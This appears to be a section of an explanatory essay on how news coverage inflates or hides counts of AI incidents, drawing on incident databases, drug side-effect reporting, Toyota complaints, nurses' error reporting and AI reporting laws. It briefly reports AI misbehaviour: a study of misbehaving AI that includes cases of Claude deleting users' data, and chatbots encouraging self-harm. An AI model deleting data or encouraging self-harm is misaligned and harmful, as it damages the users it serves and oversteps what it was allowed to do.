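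This coverage had little influence on the norms that kept a doctor in charge of each scan. Regulators cleared most products to assist doctors rather than replace them. Mousa found that some malpractice insurers would cover only readings that a licensed physician had reviewed, which gives hospitals a strong reason to keep a physician involved regardless of what newspapers predict. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents American medical licensing boards, advised that physicians remain responsible for decisions they make with AI, much as the ABA did for lawyers.

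Insurers can also spread a technology too early. In the early 2000s Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people, began paying extra when radiologists used an older kind of software to mark suspicious spots on mammograms. Most clinics adopted it. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared more than 600,000 mammograms read with and without the software and found no improvement in accuracy.

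A doctor's signature is also a weaker safeguard than it appears. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms to rate, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%. All of them had reviewed every image, as the insurers' rule would require. A professional norm requiring caseworkers to review every fraud flag could fail in the same way.

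## How news coverage changes the record of AI incidents

A judge who catches an invented citation often writes a decision about it, which researchers can collect. When a caseworker stops checking fraud flags and an honest claimant goes three weeks without money, nobody writes a decision, so any public record of that harm probably exists because a journalist wrote about it.

The main public databases of AI incidents consist mostly of news reports. Researchers and insurers use them to judge whether AI is becoming more dangerous, and the number of entries has grown quickly. But the count alone doesn't show whether that growth comes from more harm, more use of AI or more news coverage.

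### How an article becomes a record

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is an archive run by human editors. Anyone can submit a document, usually a news article, through a web form, and the editors attach it to an incident, meaning one event in which an AI system contributed to harm or nearly did. In March 2025 the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 documents, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). Some incidents had a single document and one had 58.

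*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires an incident to involve a specific event, an identifiable AI system, and harm or near harm that probably would not have happened in the same way without that system. At least one source must support all of this. A near miss counts if something outside the system prevented the harm, as when a bank employee stops a victim from sending money to a voice-cloning scammer. Annoyance alone doesn't count, nor does an error that never leaves testing or a private draft. For example, an invented citation in a lawyer's brief becomes an incident only when the lawyer files the brief.

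When a second newspaper covers the same event, the editors add its article to the existing incident. They do the same with a later lawsuit, fine or apology. Heavy coverage of one scandal therefore adds documents without inflating the number of incidents. The first article still matters because an event can't enter the database without a source.

In the imaginary county, one article about the 700 honest claimants would probably add one incident to a database of AI harms. The celebratory article about the 300 cheats could do the same if it mentioned the 700 further down and someone noticed. Most contributors submit an incident after reading an article about it, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Few people who have just read about a successful crackdown on fraud would think of submitting it.

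The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, uses software to find AI incidents in news coverage. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then read summaries of the roughly 1,000 daily events that involve AI and label each one an incident if it caused harm, a hazard if it could plausibly have done so, and otherwise unrelated.

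The models then label each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. Suppose three newspapers cover the county's software. One describes a family that couldn't pay the rent, and two warn that such software could hurt people. The event would be recorded as a hazard, although the family was harmed. The frame most outlets choose can thus affect whether a harm is recorded as one. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

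Finally, a model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and decides whether to merge them. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A scandal that stays in the news for years, as Robodebt did, could therefore produce many entries.

Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search returned 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an almost tenfold rise. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, too few to show a trend.

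In the spring of 2026, the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and the AIID listed 1,460. Both draw largely on the same kind of news, so differences in method probably explain much of the gap.

Merging too many reports can erase separate incidents. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) grouped online posts about misbehaving AI systems and found that software could combine unrelated cases, such as those of several users whose data Anthropic's Claude had deleted. Researchers checked every group of three or more posts by hand. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which combined three databases into 1,901 incidents, instructed a language model to keep records separate when in doubt, because losing an incident is worse than leaving a duplicate. That rule works well for an archive but makes totals slightly too high.

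### Harms that leave no record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone must detect the harm, recognize that an AI system was involved, make a record that survives, and pass it to a person who will publish it. The database must then pick up the publication, and the event must fit its definition of an incident. If each filter let through 60% of cases, fewer than 5% would reach the database.

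A shocking answer from an American chatbot passes the filters easily if it spreads on social media. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model, used in a country where few people speak English, that penalizes residents of certain postcodes until the lender replaces it. No borrower can afford to sue. Such a harm could affect far more people and still never enter the record.

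*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 child-related AI incidents from three databases. It suggests that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, are underrepresented because they rarely produce an event to report. Every account in the data came from an adult intermediary, such as a reporter, lawyer or regulator, rather than directly from a child.

Officials' over-reliance on AI is another slow harm that seldom produces an event to report. An audit might find it, but the AIID's editors usually classify a study that reports only an error rate as an "issue", a category for dangers without a specific event. An audit could therefore show that thousands of flags were wrong without adding to the count of incidents, unless it also described traceable decisions.

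The AI Incident Database counts an event once, whatever its size. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which is a single incident although the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents. The paper could not give an exact start date, because nobody knows when the faulty parts of the system came into use, or an exact end date, because some families lost custody of their children. Splitting the scandal into one incident per family would have made the Netherlands look like the most dangerous country in the database.

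The legal cases described earlier suggest how much the general databases miss. Charlotin's collection of court decisions about AI-invented material is larger than the AIID was in the spring of 2026, although the AIID covers every kind of AI harm. Courts are probably not where AI does the most damage, but they publish written findings, which welfare offices seldom do.

### A simple model of reporting

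The number of reported incidents equals the number of incidents multiplied by the share that gets reported. If AI systems in a country's public offices cause 1,000 incidents a year and 5% reach a database, the database gains 50 entries. If a scandal then makes reporters curious and victims angry, and the share rises to 15%, the database gains 150 entries the next year, even though the systems still cause 1,000 incidents.

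Such a jump doesn't require a dramatic change in anyone's behavior. If six filters each pass 60% of cases, raising three of them to 90% would increase the chance of a case passing all six from about 5% to about 16%. Publicity could plausibly do this by teaching victims to suspect the software, giving them someone to tell, and making editors more interested in their stories.

The model also works in reverse. After a scandal, staff may fear punishment and stop recording their own errors.

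| | Incidents | Chance of a report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary year | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| After alarmed coverage, if victims come forward | 1,000 | 15% | 150 |
| After alarmed coverage, if staff hide errors | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |

In the last row, harm has doubled, but an official reading the database would see a drop of one fifth and might conclude that the reforms had worked.

A count of reported incidents depends on how much people use AI, how much harm each use causes, and how likely that harm is to be reported. Publicity can affect all three. If a story about the 700 leads caseworkers to check more carefully, actual harm falls while reports of it rise.

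*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, describes two opposing biases in the AI Incident Database (AIID). Public attention leads to more entries and tends to grow along with AI use, so incidents and use can appear linked even if neither affects the other. But as AI becomes routine, reporters lose interest in ordinary failures. The proposal suggests that this loss of interest probably matters much more, which would mean that the database increasingly understates harm. This is a judgment, since nobody knows the true number of incidents.

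### Television and side effects

Stimulated reporting is better documented in medicine, because health agencies have counted side effects for decades. Eltroxin, a thyroid drug commonly used in New Zealand, changed in appearance in 2007 after production moved to another factory. The active ingredient stayed the same, but some patients said they felt ill. According to *Thyroxine* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2010), rumors spread that the tablets came from India and contained genetically modified ingredients.

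*Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported* (Faasse, Gamble and colleagues, 2012) compared side-effect reports in the month before and the month after television bulletins about the drug. Reports rose by 1,866% after the first bulletin. Reports of the symptoms mentioned in the bulletins also rose, which is hard to explain by the drug's chemistry.

A later New Zealand case allows a comparison between newspapers and television. In 2017 the government's drug-buying agency moved 45,000 patients to a different version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) followed the monthly reports.

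| Period | Average reports per month |
|---|---|
| Before any coverage | 6 |
| After three newspaper and online articles | 26 |
| During four television bulletins | 79 |

Reports returned to about their starting level after each burst of coverage. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the bulletins mentioned, rose from fewer than one a month to 24. But reports of symptoms the bulletins left out also rose somewhat, so the coverage may have made patients more alert to side effects in general. Reports also swung widely from month to month around the television average, and the rise in that average only just reached statistical significance (p = .046).

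The broadcaster's second bulletin then covered the reports themselves, announcing that more than 200 people had reported reactions, some of them life-threatening. Judging by the monthly averages, a good part of those reports had probably arrived after its first bulletin, three weeks earlier. The same could happen with a database of AI incidents if news coverage prompts more reports and journalists then cite the rising total as evidence that AI is getting worse.

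Some of the extra reports probably described real suffering. People who expect a side effect sometimes develop it, which doctors call the nocebo effect, and MacKrill and colleagues attribute much of the rise in reports to it. Coverage may therefore have raised the number of incidents as well as the chance that each one was reported. This matters less for a benefits office, because reading an article can't make an office stop someone's payment. It could matter for less tangible harms, such as the distress of feeling watched.

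France had a similar episode in 2017, when a new formula of the thyroid drug Levothyrox came out amid heavy news coverage. Patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects, 42% of all those collected in the country that year, according to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*. Pharmacologists who looked for a physical explanation found none.

Not all such reports are imaginary. In Israel, the formula of a thyroid drug changed in February 2011. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* reports that doctors saw patients with hormone problems but didn't connect them to the change because they hadn't heard about it. Health staff passed on only some of the cases, and the health ministry later told the manufacturer to warn doctors and patients to watch for problems. Too little publicity hid a possible danger in Israel, whereas the publicity in New Zealand may have exaggerated one. Similarly, a caseworker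 who doesn't know that the office has installed new software can't report that the software made a mistake.

### Toyota's sudden acceleration

On September 29, 2009, Toyota warned American drivers that floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal. Complaints of sudden acceleration to the federal regulator, NHTSA, then rose quickly. In March 2010, The Truth About Cars (2010), a trade site skeptical of the scare, calculated that more than half of those made against Toyota since 2005 came after the warning.

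Before the warning, Toyota had 4.81 complaints per 100,000 cars sold and Ford had 3.12. But *Unintended Acceleration In Toyotas* (The Truth About Cars, 2010) reports that after NHTSA reviewed the complaints by hand, Toyota's rate before the warning was level with those of General Motors and Chrysler and below Ford's. A comparison of total complaints in early 2010 would have made Toyota's cars look far more dangerous than other makers' cars.

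But Toyota's cars did have defects. It recalled nearly eight million vehicles in 2009 and 2010 because of trapped and sticking pedals, and paid $48.8 million in penalties, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. NHTSA and NASA engineers found no electronic fault that would explain the dangerous cases, and they attributed many others to drivers who pressed the wrong pedal. In 2014 Toyota admitted that it had misled the public about the two pedal defects and agreed to pay $1.2 billion. The surge in complaints greatly exaggerated how much worse Toyota was than its rivals, but it also kept pressure on the company while it was misleading the public.

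The warning, the recalls and the news stories came close together, so the complaints can't show how much each contributed. Toyota's letters to owners may have prompted many of them.

### Nurses who fear to report

Publicity can prompt more complaints from patients and drivers, who are blaming someone else. It can also discourage nurses from reporting medication errors, because they are usually reporting their own mistakes.

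In March 2022 a Tennessee court convicted a nurse, RaDonda Vaught, of criminally negligent homicide after a fatal medication error. She had reported the mistake promptly, as her hospital required, and lost her job. For *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* (2024), Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues interviewed eight nurses at one hospital that spring and summer. All agreed that the publicity might affect whether nurses reported errors promptly. Some expected colleagues to play down mistakes or blame someone else.

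Eight volunteers from one hospital can't represent all nurses. They described their fears rather than their behavior, and the interviewers did not count error reports before and after the conviction. Their fear also had sources other than news coverage, since a nurse who never watched the news would still have reason to worry about prosecution. After a different highly publicized case in 2011, close to a third of nurses in a Washington State survey said they hesitated to report errors, but many of them may have hesitated before the case too.

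Records from English hospitals give indirect support. Researchers compared hospitals' error reports with other measures in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* Reporting rates were somewhat higher where staff said that managers encouraged reporting, kept reports confidential and explained what had changed afterwards, and lower where hospitals penalized staff. Reporting rates had no significant link with death rates, so hospitals with more reports were not evidently more dangerous. The correlations were weak (at most 0.26, where 1 would be a perfect match), and the researchers did not measure press coverage. But if a scandal makes managers more punitive, these figures suggest that reporting would fall.

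Bad press therefore probably increases reports from people who were harmed and reduces reports from people who might be blamed. After a story about the 700, the county could receive more complaints from claimants while its caseworkers log fewer of their own mistakes. A news-based database would show incidents rising, and the office's internal log would show them falling. An official who saw only one of these records would be misled about whether incidents were becoming more common.

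### Laws that require reports

Reporting laws could make the record of AI incidents less dependent on news, because they require a company or agency to report an incident whether or not a journalist has heard of it. The American order on crashes involving driver-assistance systems works this way, but laws specific to AI are newer and narrower.

| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Start |
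|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, with duties for organizations that use the systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major infrastructure failure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the most urgent cases | December 2027 for most uses in public offices |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Developers | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
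| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Certain deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, or loss of control | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | January 2027 |

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect a few days earlier postponed them, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an information site about the AI Act. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in fields such as education, employment and access to essential services, and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into regulated products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The law firm Pinsent Masons counts incident reporting among the high-risk rules. The reporting duty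 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it has little to apply to until the high-risk rules take effect.

The same law centralized part of the supervision. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU's AI Office will directly receive serious-incident reports on some systems, including systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

Of these laws, only the EU's applies to public bodies that use AI. A welfare office in the EU will have to tell the system's provider and the national authority when it identifies a serious incident. The police can withhold sensitive operational data. The Act doesn't apply to military systems, so it wouldn't cover an incident like the Minab strike. The California and New York laws apply only to a handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. A county in either state that wrongly stopped 700 payments wouldn't have to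 report it under those laws, even if its software ran on one of those models.

A European county might not have to report this either. Losing three weeks' benefits is not a death or a serious injury, so the office would have to report it only if it concluded that its own software had breached the claimants' fundamental rights. Few offices would conclude that without prompting. Mengesha and colleagues object that the EU's definition leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them, but authorities could then receive thousands of trivial reports and miss the important ones.

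These laws also keep most of the information from the public. Mengesha and colleagues point out that EU reports will go to different authorities, with no duty to combine or publish them, and that neither American law requires the reports to be published. California will publish an anonymized summary each year, starting in 2027. Researchers will still rely on news-based databases, even where the law requires reporting.

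The English hospital data suggest that people report more when their reports stay confidential, but confidentiality also means that nobody outside can check whether companies are reporting honestly. Authorities could reduce this problem by publishing the number of reports, their severity and the type of system involved without naming the people who filed them.

Compulsory reports can also contain more than news articles do. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asked companies to reconstruct the chain of events and analyze the root cause. The public databases mostly hold enough information to classify an incident but not enough to explain it. But Paeth and colleagues warn that logs may be missing or destroyed, so some facts will remain unknown whatever the law requires.

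### Telling more harm from more reporting

Serious harms are usually reported even when they receive little attention, so publicity should mostly add reports of minor ones. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 incidents are serious, and 60% of those are recorded, compared with 4% of the rest. The record would then contain about 50 incidents. That number could triple because publicity brings out minor complaints or because harm has tripled.

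| | Serious reports | Minor reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 12 | 39 | 51 |
| Same harm, more reporting | 13 | 137 | 150 |
| Three times the harm, same reporting | 36 | 118 | 154 |

The totals are almost the same, but the number of serious reports barely changes in one case and triples in the other. This severity check fails when the coverage is about a serious harm. In New Zealand, reports of suicidal thoughts rose more than reports of any other symptom MacKrill and colleagues tracked, and that rise would have looked like a sign of real danger under this check.

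Dates can also help researchers distinguish changes in reporting from changes in harm, because the AIID stores the date of an event separately from the date of each document about it. If a scandal prompts many reports of events from years earlier, reporting has changed more than harm has. Researchers can compare the system in the news with a similar one that isn't, much as Toyota's complaint rate can be compared with Ford's. This works only if the publicity doesn't affect reports about the other system.

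Counts of use show whether a system has become more harmful or only more common. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Americans had about 4 million chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. The number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds, but their share fell from 60% to about 33%. Both changes matter to a regulator, because more people were at risk even though the average conversation was safer.

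The estimate depends heavily on figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that other chatbots performed similarly, including companion apps popular with teenagers, which might perform much worse. Once they allowed for uncertainty, they gave a 59% probability that harm per conversation was falling while use grew, and a 10% probability that both were rising. The direction was unclear in the remaining 32%.

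One argument for comparing two periods is that a constant bias cancels out. If a database always records 5% of incidents, twice as many entries means twice as many incidents. But stimulated reporting, in which news coverage prompts people to report more of the incidents that occur, changes that percentage. The comparison is therefore least reliable just after a scandal, when officials are most likely to ask for one.

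Epidemiologists sometimes estimate how many cases they have missed by comparing two incomplete lists. If one list has 100 cases, another has 80 and they share 40, the second list includes 40% of the cases on the first. If it also includes 40% of all cases, there are about 200 in total. The method assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a case more likely to appear on the other. The AIID and the OECD's monitor draw on many of the same newspapers, so they overlap more than they would by chance, and the method would give a total that was much too low. Comparing news stories with complaints to an ombudsman would work somewhat better, as long as the reporters hadn't found their stories through the ombudsman.

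An independent audit avoids the problem because the auditor picks cases at random instead of waiting for complaints. Suppose a benefits office decides 50,000 claims a year. Auditors examine 500 and find that the office wrongly delayed 10, or 2%, which suggests about 1,000 wrongful delays in all. If the public record contains 50, about 5% of wrongful delays were reported. If the record contains 150 a year later and a new audit still finds about 2%, the rise came from more reporting.

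An audit needs a large sample to detect small changes in harm. If it finds 10 errors in 500 claims, the true total number of errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 500 to 1,800, so the audit could detect a tripling of harm but not a 20% rise. Examining 5,000 claims would narrow the range to roughly 800 to 1,200. Auditors also need the case files, and an office that fears bad coverage may not hand them over unless a law requires it.
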